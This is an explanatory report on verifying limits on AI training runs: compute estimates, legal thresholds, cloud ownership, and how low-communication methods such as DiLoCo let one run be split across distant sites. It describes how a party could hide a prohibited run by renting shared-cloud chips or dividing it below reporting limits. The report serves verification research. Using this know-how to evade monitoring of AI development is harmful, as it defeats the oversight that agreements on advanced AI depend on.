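# Hidden AI training runs in shared clouds and across separate sites, and what monitors can detect

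## Training runs, rented computing and the limits an agreement would set

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially changes one. Specialised chips process large amounts of text or other data, often for months, and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Several proposals for an international agreement to restrain advanced AI would cap the size of these runs. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but large-scale training is harder to conceal because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data center that draws a great deal of power (Sastry et al., 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

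A cap still needs a way to show that nobody is secretly exceeding it. A party that wanted to cheat could build a hidden data center, rent chips as one of many customers in a commercial cloud, or divide the run among distant sites. With either of the last two methods, it might use hardware that inspectors already know about and have no reason to suspect.

### How large a run is, and what it needs

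The usual measure of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on numbers with a decimal point. For language models a short formula gives a good approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments that developers split the training text into. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 3.3 ×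 10^24 FLOP.

Developers often do not publish these numbers. An outsider can instead estimate the computation used in a run by multiplying the number of chips by their theoretical speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of that speed the run actually achieves.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP that has to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, must average about 1.16 × 10^19 operations per second. An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick for AI hardware, can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 4 × 10^14 at 40% utilisation. The run therefore needs about 29,000 H100s. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and a whole data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the nonprofit Epoch AI. With servers and cooling included, the run needs about 1.4 kilowatts per chip,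 or about 40 megawatts in total.

The power figure agrees fairly well with an estimate for a real run. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, an average of 1.26 kilowatts per chip. In the same analysis, Epoch AI assumes a rental price of around $2 per H100-hour. At that price, the 100-day example would cost about $140 million.

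The chip count is less firm, because it depends on the number format and the length of the run. H100s work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a run that used 8-bit numbers throughout, at the same utilisation, would need only about 15,000 chips and 20 megawatts. A longer run also needs fewer chips, and the original example would need about 11,000 if spread over nine months. Epoch AI estimates that the longest run worth doing is about nine months, because a rival who started later with better chips and methods would overtake a slower one. This assumes that others keep making progress. If an agreement had stopped them, a cheat would lose less by going slowly, so the nine-month limit probably matters less for a hidden run than for a commercial one.

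The example is not especially large by the standards of late 2026. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though Epoch AI cautions that this figure is based largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

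Newer models have probably used more training compute. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated from the companies' power capacity that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud each took about 10^27 FLOP. Another LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for what is "probably Mythos 5". These estimates are inferred from hardware, and the true figures could differ considerably. Still larger models may be coming. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reported in December that Grok 5 remained unreleased, and that Musk had spoken in April of models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters in training. The formula cannot convert those sizes into FLOP without the number of tokens and the number of parameters active at a time.

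### One site, many sites, or no coordinator

Developers have traditionally put all the chips for a training run in one place because the chips have to exchange data constantly. A large model does not fit on a single chip: DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore spread each copy of the model, called a replica, over many chips. They run many replicas side by side, each on its own share of the data, and the replicas regularly combine their updates so that they remain the same model. In a conventional run, they combine updates at every step, over very fast network equipment that works best within one cluster.

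The need for electricity is now pushing developers away from this arrangement. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, and projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more. Few places can supply that much power quickly, so some companies have combined several data centers. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, but neither has published the distances between its sites. Low-communication training, a family of methods in which groups of chips work for many steps before they exchange updates, makes longer distances practical.

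Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed from decentralised training, which policy writing often confuses. In *distributed training*, one central party coordinates a run across physically distant pools of hardware; their example is GPT-4.5. In *decentralised training*, a community contributes the hardware and there is no central coordinator. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on chips from many contributors. The distinction is not exact, because they add that no training protocol was fully decentralised when they wrote in 2025.

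Distributed and decentralised training raise different problems for a monitor. A government or company that wants to train a prohibited model in secret will probably keep control of the run itself, which makes distributed training the more relevant threat. A decentralised project is hard to hide because it has to attract contributors, but there may be no single operator who can be held responsible for the run or switch it off.

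Distributed training also makes it easier to evade a rule based on the size of a training run. Kryś and colleagues describe an actor who divides one run into smaller workloads and places them with different cloud providers. They call this *compute structuring*, which recalls "structuring" in banking, where someone splits deposits to stay below a reporting limit.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

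Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These "hyperscalers" use some of it for their own models and products, and all except Meta run large cloud businesses. Smaller firms such as CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Nscale, often called neoclouds, specialise in renting out AI chips.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Some of the world's largest legitimate training runs therefore already use rented chips, so a monitor can infer little just from seeing a customer rent tens of thousands of them.

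There can also be intermediaries between the owner of the computers and the user. Microsoft obtains some capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. The company that runs the building may then have no direct dealings with whoever is running the job. Customers may also be in another country. Chinese companies, for example, can rent computing power abroad, which proposed US rules on remote access have sought to restrict.

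Even the largest sites can have several users. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* identified Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center in November 2026. The site belongs to SpaceX, which took over xAI. SpaceX trains Grok 5 there and also supplies computing power to Anthropic, a direct competitor, under an agreement covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips, 凤凰网 reported, citing a company filing with the US securities regulator. Epoch AI's table of sites lists the software company Cursor as a third user.

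The 29,000-chip run would be inconspicuous when measured against the world's supply of AI hardware. By the end of 2025, buyers had taken delivery of the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and the run would occupy roughly one part in 700 of that. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together use under half of the total. The remainder goes to recommendation systems, other AI products and a large number of cloud customers. The run would also take up less than 3% of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI forecast would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026.

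The run would take up a larger share of a smaller provider's capacity. CoreWeave's data center in Denton, Texas, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, according to the same table, and the run would fill more than a fifth of it for over three months. The sales staff will also know the name of a customer who spends $140 million in that time, although it may only be the name of a reseller.

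### The thresholds in law and in proposals

The legal compute thresholds now in force attach duties to large models but do not forbid them. The table also lists the hardware that a run exactly at each threshold would need under the worked example's assumptions.

| Threshold | Source | Status, December 2026 | What it triggers | H100s and power for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Proposal | Approval and monitoring | 3 chips, 4 kW |
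| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Proposal | Prohibition | 290 chips, 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | In force | Risk assessment, mitigation, incident reports | 2,900 chips, 4 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | In force | Published safety information, incident reports | 29,000 chips, 40 MW |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. The developer must then assess and mitigate those risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). These duties have applied since August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. They must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with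 annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above a threshold and set a separate threshold for large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

All of these rules rely on developers' own reports. Ansari finds no independent technical mechanism in the EU, the US or the UK for checking that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. Self-reporting may be tolerable for a law that covers well-known companies with products to sell, but it would not reassure a rival state.

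*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest limits. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk, and no state has adopted it. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upwards. For post-training, the further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10^23 FLOP.

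Several models that anyone can already download were trained with more computation than the upper limit would allow, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues argue that the limit should be this low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms keep raising what a given amount of computation can achieve.

A lower limit is much harder to verify. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^24 shrinks the smallest prohibited run from 29,000 chips to 290, and its power draw from that of a large industrial plant to what an ordinary commercial building might use. Most research on verification deals with larger runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months.

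Scher and colleagues try to close the gap with a second rule, which forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The rule would therefore work against a single small cluster, but enforcement would depend much more on finding the chips and on catching anyone who links many small clusters together.

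### The verifier's two questions

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two parts. The first is to check that a party's declared uses of computing power comply with the rules. The second is to establish that there are no undeclared uses. This means checking that all uses of the known data centers are accounted for, and that there is no undeclared computing power, whether in a hidden data center or in a large scattered collection of chips.

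A tenant in a shared cloud can violate the agreement using a small part of the hardware, even if the building is on the register and its owner is honest. An inspector who has confirmed the number of chips and the electricity bill still has to learn what each customer was running. Where a reseller stands between the owner and the customer, two or three companies may hold the necessary records.

Splitting a run makes both questions harder to answer. If the 10^26 example were split into ten equal parts, each would need about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, before any loss of efficiency. If the parts are in known data centers, each provider sees a medium-sized customer, and only someone who can combine the providers' records can see the total. Kryś and colleagues expect detection to be challenging unless providers share information.

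If some parts of a training run are in undeclared facilities, each facility can be a tenth of the size that a single-site run would require, so monitors looking for hidden computing power have to search for much smaller buildings. Outside observers are far from doing this. Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI Data Center* that the sites it tracks held 26% of the world's AI computing power in March 2026. It looked for the largest sites first and thinks it has missed few of them. The other 74%, equal to about 15 million H100s and presumably almost all in lawful use, is at sites not on its public list.

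## How one training run is divided among distant sites

Whether a developer can spread one run over many smaller sites depends mainly on how much data the chips have to exchange and how long they can go between exchanges. Links between data centers usually carry much less data than links inside one, and distance adds a delay of about 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km of optical fibre. Researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind, have openly published methods that work within these limits, aiming to make use of scattered chips and ordinary network connections.

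### What ordinary training sends between chips

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, typically 1 million to 10 million tokens (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *The Life of a Token*). The chips then compute a gradient, a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how to change the weights to reduce the model's errors. Large runs usually combine several ways of dividing this work.

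In *data parallelism*, described earlier, replicas work on different data and combine their updates at every step by averaging their gradients. This takes only one exchange per step, but the gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. Avesani and colleagues give the example of a small model with 128 million parameters, whose gradient takes up 256 megabytes.

Replicas can combine their gradients by forming a ring, instead of each sending its whole gradient to all the others. Each replica passes pieces of its gradient to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sums on. The completed sums then go round the ring again until every replica has all of them. With n replicas, each sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradient, which is less than double however many take part.

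*Pipeline parallelism* divides the model itself. A language model consists of layers that process text in sequence, and each chip holds a few consecutive layers. Each chip sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the chip with the next layers, and later receives gradients back. In the same small example, 50 megabytes cross each boundary in each direction during a pass through the model that takes 240 milliseconds forward and 480 back. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) reports that a single transfer in large models is often well above 32 megabytes, and one step involves many transfers.

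*Tensor parallelism* splits the arithmetic inside each layer among several chips. The chips have to combine their partial results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In the example, they exchange 50 megabytes every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass, or about 270 gigabits per second. A signal travels only about 300 km through fibre in that time, so distance rules out tensor parallelism between remote sites even if the link has unlimited capacity. Developers normally keep it within one server.

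Data parallelism is the best candidate for long distances because its exchanges are the least frequent, but in its ordinary form it still needs a very fast link. A model with 100 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, has a gradient of 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. If each step takes 10 seconds, the replicas have to exchange 160 gigabits per second throughout the run.

### Training alone and averaging later

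The obvious way to reduce this traffic is to exchange less often. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training procedure, the chips compute a gradient on a small sample of data, change the weights slightly and repeat. In *local SGD*, each replica does this alone, and the replicas average their weights only occasionally.

Stich (2018) proved in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* that local SGD can match ordinary training for the same number of gradients, while cutting the number of exchanges by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps. A run of a million steps could therefore need up to 1,000 times fewer exchanges. The proof covers convex problems, where any downhill path leads to the lowest error. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the case for using local SGD on language models depends on experiments.

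Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the idea to language models. DiLoCo stands for "distributed low-communication" training, and one round of it works as follows:

1. All sites start from the same shared weights.
2. Each site trains its own replica for H steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. This inner training uses AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models. In the main experiments H was 500.
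3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old shared weights, and the sites average these differences.
4. An outer optimiser applies the average difference to the shared weights. Every site copies the result and starts the next round.

The outer optimiser is a rule called Nesterov momentum. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, write it out in full, and with their version of the rule the whole update is:

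Δₜ = (1/k) × Σᵢ (θₜ₋₁ − θᵢ,ₜ)

mₜ = μ × mₜ₋₁ + Δₜ

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α × (Δₜ + μ × mₜ)

Here t is the number of the round and k is the number of sites. θₜ₋₁ stands for the shared weights at the start of the round, θᵢ,ₜ for site i's weights after its H steps, and θₜ for the new shared weights. The sum Σᵢ runs over all sites, so Δₜ is the average difference, also called the outer gradient. The momentum mₜ is a running total of past differences and starts at zero. The number μ sets how much of the momentum carries over to the next round, and α, the outer learning rate, sets the size of the update. DiLoCo uses μ = 0.9 and α = 0.7.

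Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94, an average decrease of 0.08. In the first round the momentum is also 0.08, so the new value is 1.00 − 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.894. Plain averaging (μ = 0, α = 1) would give 0.92. The outer optimiser therefore moves the weight further in the direction the sites agree on, and momentum adds to this effect in later rounds.

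Douillard, Feng and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models with 60 to 400 million parameters, usually starting from a partly trained model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With eight replicas of a 150-million-parameter model, DiLoCo reached 15.02, while data parallelism with the same computation and data reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. Perplexity rose by 2.9% when the replicas took 1,000 steps between exchanges instead of 50, because they drifted further apart. The final result was about the same whether the sites trained on similar text or on different kinds of text.

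DiLoCo divides the data among sites, but each site needs a complete copy of the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the weights and the inner optimiser's records take up about 1,200 gigabytes at 4 bytes per number. That would fill the memory of 15 H100s, and activations need additional memory. The minimum size for a useful site is therefore low, close to the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities.

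### Exchanging a piece at a time, in fewer bits

DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but the remaining traffic comes in bursts. After every H steps, each site has to send a difference for every weight and then wait for the result. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments of about three layers. Sites still exchange each fragment every H steps, but they exchange different fragments at different times, which spreads out the traffic.

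In Streaming DiLoCo, the sites also continue training while a fragment is in transit. The updated fragment arrives a few steps late, and the site can blend it with the version it trained in the meantime. In the paper's tests, a delay of up to 10 steps increased the model's error by less than 0.2%. Streaming DiLoCo recommends a delay of no more than five steps, since a longer one does little more to keep the chips busy.

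The third change is to round each difference to 4 bits before sending it. In a test that trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens, data parallelism exchanged 441 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 1.1 terabytes, with similar results on most benchmarks. Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 400 times less data because it exchanged each weight 100 times less often and used a quarter as many bits each time.

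These changes depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports an experiment that overlapped training and communication for a 1.5-billion-parameter model without dividing the model into fragments. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and after about 500 with another.

Simple rounding does not work well much below 4 bits. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), rounding the differences to 4 bits raised the error by 0.09% compared with 16 bits, but rounding them to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

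*Error feedback* makes it possible to send less without losing information for good. Each site keeps a record of what it has not sent and adds it to the next difference:

sᵢ,ₜ = (θₜ₋₁ − θᵢ,ₜ) + eᵢ,ₜ₋₁

eᵢ,ₜ = sᵢ,ₜ − C(sᵢ,ₜ)

The record, eᵢ,ₜ, starts at zero. The site would ideally send sᵢ,ₜ, but sends only the compressed version, C(sᵢ,ₜ). If it can send only whole units and a weight changes by 0.3 units in every round, the site sends nothing for three rounds while the record grows to 0.9. In the fourth round the total reaches 1.2, so the site sends 1 and keeps 0.2. Without the record, the change would never reach the other sites.

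Miahi and Belilovsky combined error feedback with DiLoCo in reinforcement learning. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each site's message shrank from 30.5 to 1.77 gigabytes, and the models learned as well as with uncompressed DiLoCo.

### Late, failed and mismatched sites

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all the sites to keep pace, so a slow or broken site can delay the others. The underlying DiLoCo method can tolerate missing updates, however. When Douillard, Feng and colleagues randomly dropped half of all updates in 2023 experiments, perplexity rose by only 2.1% in the harder case, where the sites had different kinds of text. Decoupled DiLoCo uses this tolerance.

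Each site, or "learner", trains continuously without waiting for the others. A central program called the syncer holds the shared weights and runs on ordinary processors, without AI chips. In the experiments, the syncer handled one of 24 fragments of the weights at every step. It collected that fragment from the learners that were ready, applied the outer update and sent the result back. It needed only one learner to proceed, but it usually had time to wait for more before the learners needed the result. A learner that missed the deadline kept training and joined a later exchange.

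The syncer gives more weight to learners that have processed more text since the last exchange. Averaging shrinks the result, because the learners' differences point in almost unrelated directions and partly cancel out. The average of 16 differences of equal size is only about a quarter as large as each of them. Douillard, Rush and colleagues solve this by averaging the sizes and the directions separately.

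In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each chip failed about once a year, so one failed somewhere every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for data parallelism, even in a version that could continue without the failed chips. A learner that has been offline for a long time copies the current state from a working one while the others continue.

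They also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's TPU chips. The slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest before they added further variation. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the system did useful work 84% of the time. When it took whichever learner was ready first, the idle time disappeared, but the average score on text benchmarks fell from 54.4 to 51.4. With the short extra wait, the score was 55.3, again with no idle time.

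Shutting down one site would slow such a run but not stop it, and a monitor cannot assume that two sites with different hardware are training different models. The learners still need regular contact with the syncer, though, so the run has a central point.

### How much bandwidth the links need

The table continues the example of a model with 100 billion parameters and steps of 10 seconds.

| Method | Data per exchange | Time between exchanges | Average rate |
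|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 2 bytes per parameter | 200 GB | 10 s | 160 Gbit/s |
| Exchange every 100 steps, 2 bytes per parameter | 200 GB | 1,000 s | 1.6 Gbit/s |
| Exchange every 100 steps, 4 bits per parameter | 50 GB | 1,000 s | 0.4 Gbit/s |

These figures are for sending the data once. In a ring of eight sites, each site sends 1.75 times as much, so the three rates become 280, 2.8 and 0.7 gigabits per second.

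The rates are also averages, and plain DiLoCo needs a link much faster than its average rate to avoid long waits. Over a link of 1.6 gigabits per second, the sites would train for 1,000 seconds and then wait another 1,000 seconds for the exchange. Cutting the wait to 50 seconds would require a link of 32 gigabits per second.

Streaming removes most of this gap. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues assume 108 layers for a model of this size, which makes 36 fragments of three layers each. At 4 bits per parameter, a fragment is about 1.4 gigabytes, and a link of 0.4 gigabits per second delivers it in 28 seconds, by which time the next fragment is due. The delay is about three steps, within the five they recommend.

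Their own simulation gives somewhat higher numbers. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, a 100-billion-parameter model needed about 300 gigabits per second with data parallelism and 1 to 5 with Streaming DiLoCo. Streaming DiLoCo needed about the same bandwidth for models with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, because larger models also take longer over each step, which leaves more time for the exchange.

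Shorter steps require more bandwidth. For a model with 5 billion parameters spread over eight data centers, Douillard, Rush and colleagues calculate that data parallelism needs 198 gigabits per second and Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 if each step takes one second. With five-second steps, the figures fall to 40 and 0.17. The ten-second steps assumed in the table may be too long for a large run. One tenth of the 29,000-chip run described earlier would have 2,900 H100s, which could process 10 million tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model in about five seconds. Five-second steps would double every rate in the table, and smaller batches would raise the rates further.

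A few gigabits per second is not much for a data center. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes 2 to 5 gigabits per second as achievable with existing internet connections between facilities, and reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of that speed. Even at 0.4 gigabits per second, though, each site would send about 430 terabytes in 100 days.

### Why reinforcement learning divides more easily

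Everything so far concerns pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, for example in mathematics or programming, and a checking program or another model scores the attempts. The developer then updates the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts. On one task, *RollPacker* (2025) measured 71% of the time for generation, 7% for scoring and 22% for updating the weights. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation can take 70% of the computing resources when attempts run to 16,000 tokens. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for very long outputs, over 90% of the time per step. The share varies with the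 model and the task.

Generating an attempt is the same kind of work as answering a customer's question. It requires a copy of the model and a problem, and groups of chips working on different attempts do not need to communicate with each other. They send the finished text to the trainer, the part of the system that updates the weights. An attempt of 16,000 tokens is only tens of kilobytes.

The larger flow goes the other way, because the trainer has to send out new weights. Inside a cluster this is quick. *Laminar* (2025) reports distributing a 72-billion-parameter model to 127 other machines in less than 1.6 seconds, while the attempts take hundreds or thousands of seconds. Over the internet it is much slower. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model with help from contributors around the world. According to Miahi and Belilovsky,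 each new version of the weights was 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes on average to reach the contributors.

The contributors kept working during those 14 minutes, using slightly older weights until the new ones arrived. Generation made up most of the project's computation and could run on consumer-grade chips.

More recent work has made the weight updates far smaller. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights do not change from one step to the next in the 16-bit format used to run the model. That format cannot register a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's value, and the changes in each step of reinforcement learning are usually smaller than that. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes accumulate until they are large enough to register in the 16-bit format.

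The trainer can therefore send only the values that have changed, and the receiving site still gets an exact copy. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced each transfer from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes. The link speed needed to keep the chips busy 90% of the time fell from about 20 gigabits per second to 0.2. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also found that very few weights change and reported a similar reduction of about 100 times.

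Delay is the main limit, because attempts made with old weights become less useful. The INTELLECT-2 system usually rejected or discarded attempts from outdated versions of the model. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) points out that some training methods need attempts from the current model and so tolerate little lag. The trainer's share of the work still needs fast links unless the developer divides it with a method like DiLoCo.

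Reinforcement learning also needs a pretrained model to start from. A party that wants to build its own in secret must first do the pretraining, which requires more communication between sites. A party that starts from a model anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1, can skip pretraining and could then place most of its remaining computation at sites that exchange very little data.

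## How far divided training has been scaled, and what it costs

Large companies have split their biggest training runs between data centers joined by very fast private fibre, while researchers and start-ups have trained much smaller models across sites connected by ordinary internet links. The internet runs are closer to the hidden training that monitors need to detect, because they need no special cables.

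### Large companies on their own networks

Google has divided training runs since at least 2023. It trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on large groups of its TPU chips in several data centers, according to its technical report, *Gemini* (2023). The groups averaged their gradients at every step, as in ordinary data parallelism. Google's network was fast enough for this, so it did not need a low-communication method.

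*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Google using the same approach for a later model, with several pods of 8,960 newer chips each. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports a "goodput" of 93% for that run, compared with 97% for Gemini 1.0 at a smaller scale. Goodput is the share of time left after failures and recovery, so it would not show whether the longer links slowed each training step.

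Some of the distances may have been short, since Epoch AI describes the Gemini 2.5 sites as nearby buildings. In a May 2025 test, the chipmaker Nvidia used a similar method to train a model with 340 billion parameters between two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft says it is building a network of large AI data centers for training across several regions.

The most detailed public analysis of a larger network is Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run. Epoch AI picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data center near each one. About 4,800 km of fibre would connect the sites. Together they would hold around 3.7 million chips and could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

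Epoch AI considered a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, trained in batches of 1.1 billion tokens. It assumed ordinary data parallelism, with a full exchange between sites after every step. Finishing in 100 days would allow about 4.8 seconds per step. To keep the delay under 5%, the sites would have to complete each exchange in less than a quarter of a second.

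Distance takes up little of that time, because a signal travels 4,800 km in only 24 milliseconds. The volume of data is harder to handle, because neighbouring sites would need links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimated that the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centres.

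Nobody has built this network, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power there. Each link adds a possible point of failure, and a network across several states needs permits in each state.

A project like this would be no harder to find than a single campus, because its smallest site would draw 300 megawatts, more than seven times as much as the whole 10^26 FLOP example. Runs like Gemini's are harder for a monitor to detect. Google already owned the data centers and the network between them, so it could divide a run without building anything an outsider would notice. A monitor would need evidence from inside the company.

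### Controlled tests of the penalty

Low-communication methods change the training procedure, so they can make the model worse. The original DiLoCo tests showed little or no harm, but they used only small models.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested how the penalty changes with model size. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using ordinary data parallelism and then DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight replicas. The replicas exchanged updates every 30 steps. Nearly all the models received 20 training tokens per parameter, which researchers commonly treat as the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Charles and colleagues tuned the settings for each combination and used the trends to choose settings for two larger models.

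The table gives the difference in loss between DiLoCo and ordinary training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a plus sign means DiLoCo did worse.

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not reported |
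| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and mostly shrinks as the model gets larger. Even small penalties matter because loss falls slowly with computation. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, doubling the computation lowers the loss by only about 3%. Offsetting the 1.1% penalty for eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters would therefore take roughly a quarter more computation.

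It is unclear whether the penalty keeps shrinking. Charles and colleagues' fitted curves imply that four replicas should do slightly better than ordinary training at 10 billion parameters, but they did slightly worse in the actual run. The prediction for two replicas held. The four-replica difference is small and may be due to the settings for that model, which were extrapolated.

In Google DeepMind's later paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, training divided among eight learners also matched data parallelism on models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. In the longest test, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 with data parallelism. That test, the largest of these comparisons, took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/3,000 of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run. The team used on the order of a thousand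 physical chips.

### Runs over ordinary internet connections

Conventional data parallelism is far too slow over a home internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years at an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Several groups have instead used low-communication methods to train models over the internet, usually with chips from outside contributors.

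In 2024, INTELLECT-1 became the first 10-billion-parameter model trained this way across the globe. It was trained with DiLoCo at up to 14 sites, each with eight H100s, on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The sites trained for 38 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for 8.3 minutes on average, so they were computing 82% of the time.

The resulting model was weak, though not much weaker than its size and training would suggest. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) found in *Covenant-72B* that INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, which was trained with somewhat more computation on a conventional cluster, scored 41.7%. The two models' scores were closer on most of the paper's other tests. Epoch AI estimated that INTELLECT-1's overall ability was similar to that of a conventionally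 trained model with a similar amount of computation.

A later project, Consilience, trained a model with 40 billion parameters, but the version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored no better than guessing on the MMLU benchmark.

Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, did much better. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that it has 72.7 billion parameters and took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Anyone with suitable hardware could take part. A checking program scored the contributions and chose at most 20 per round, with an average of 16.9. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run.

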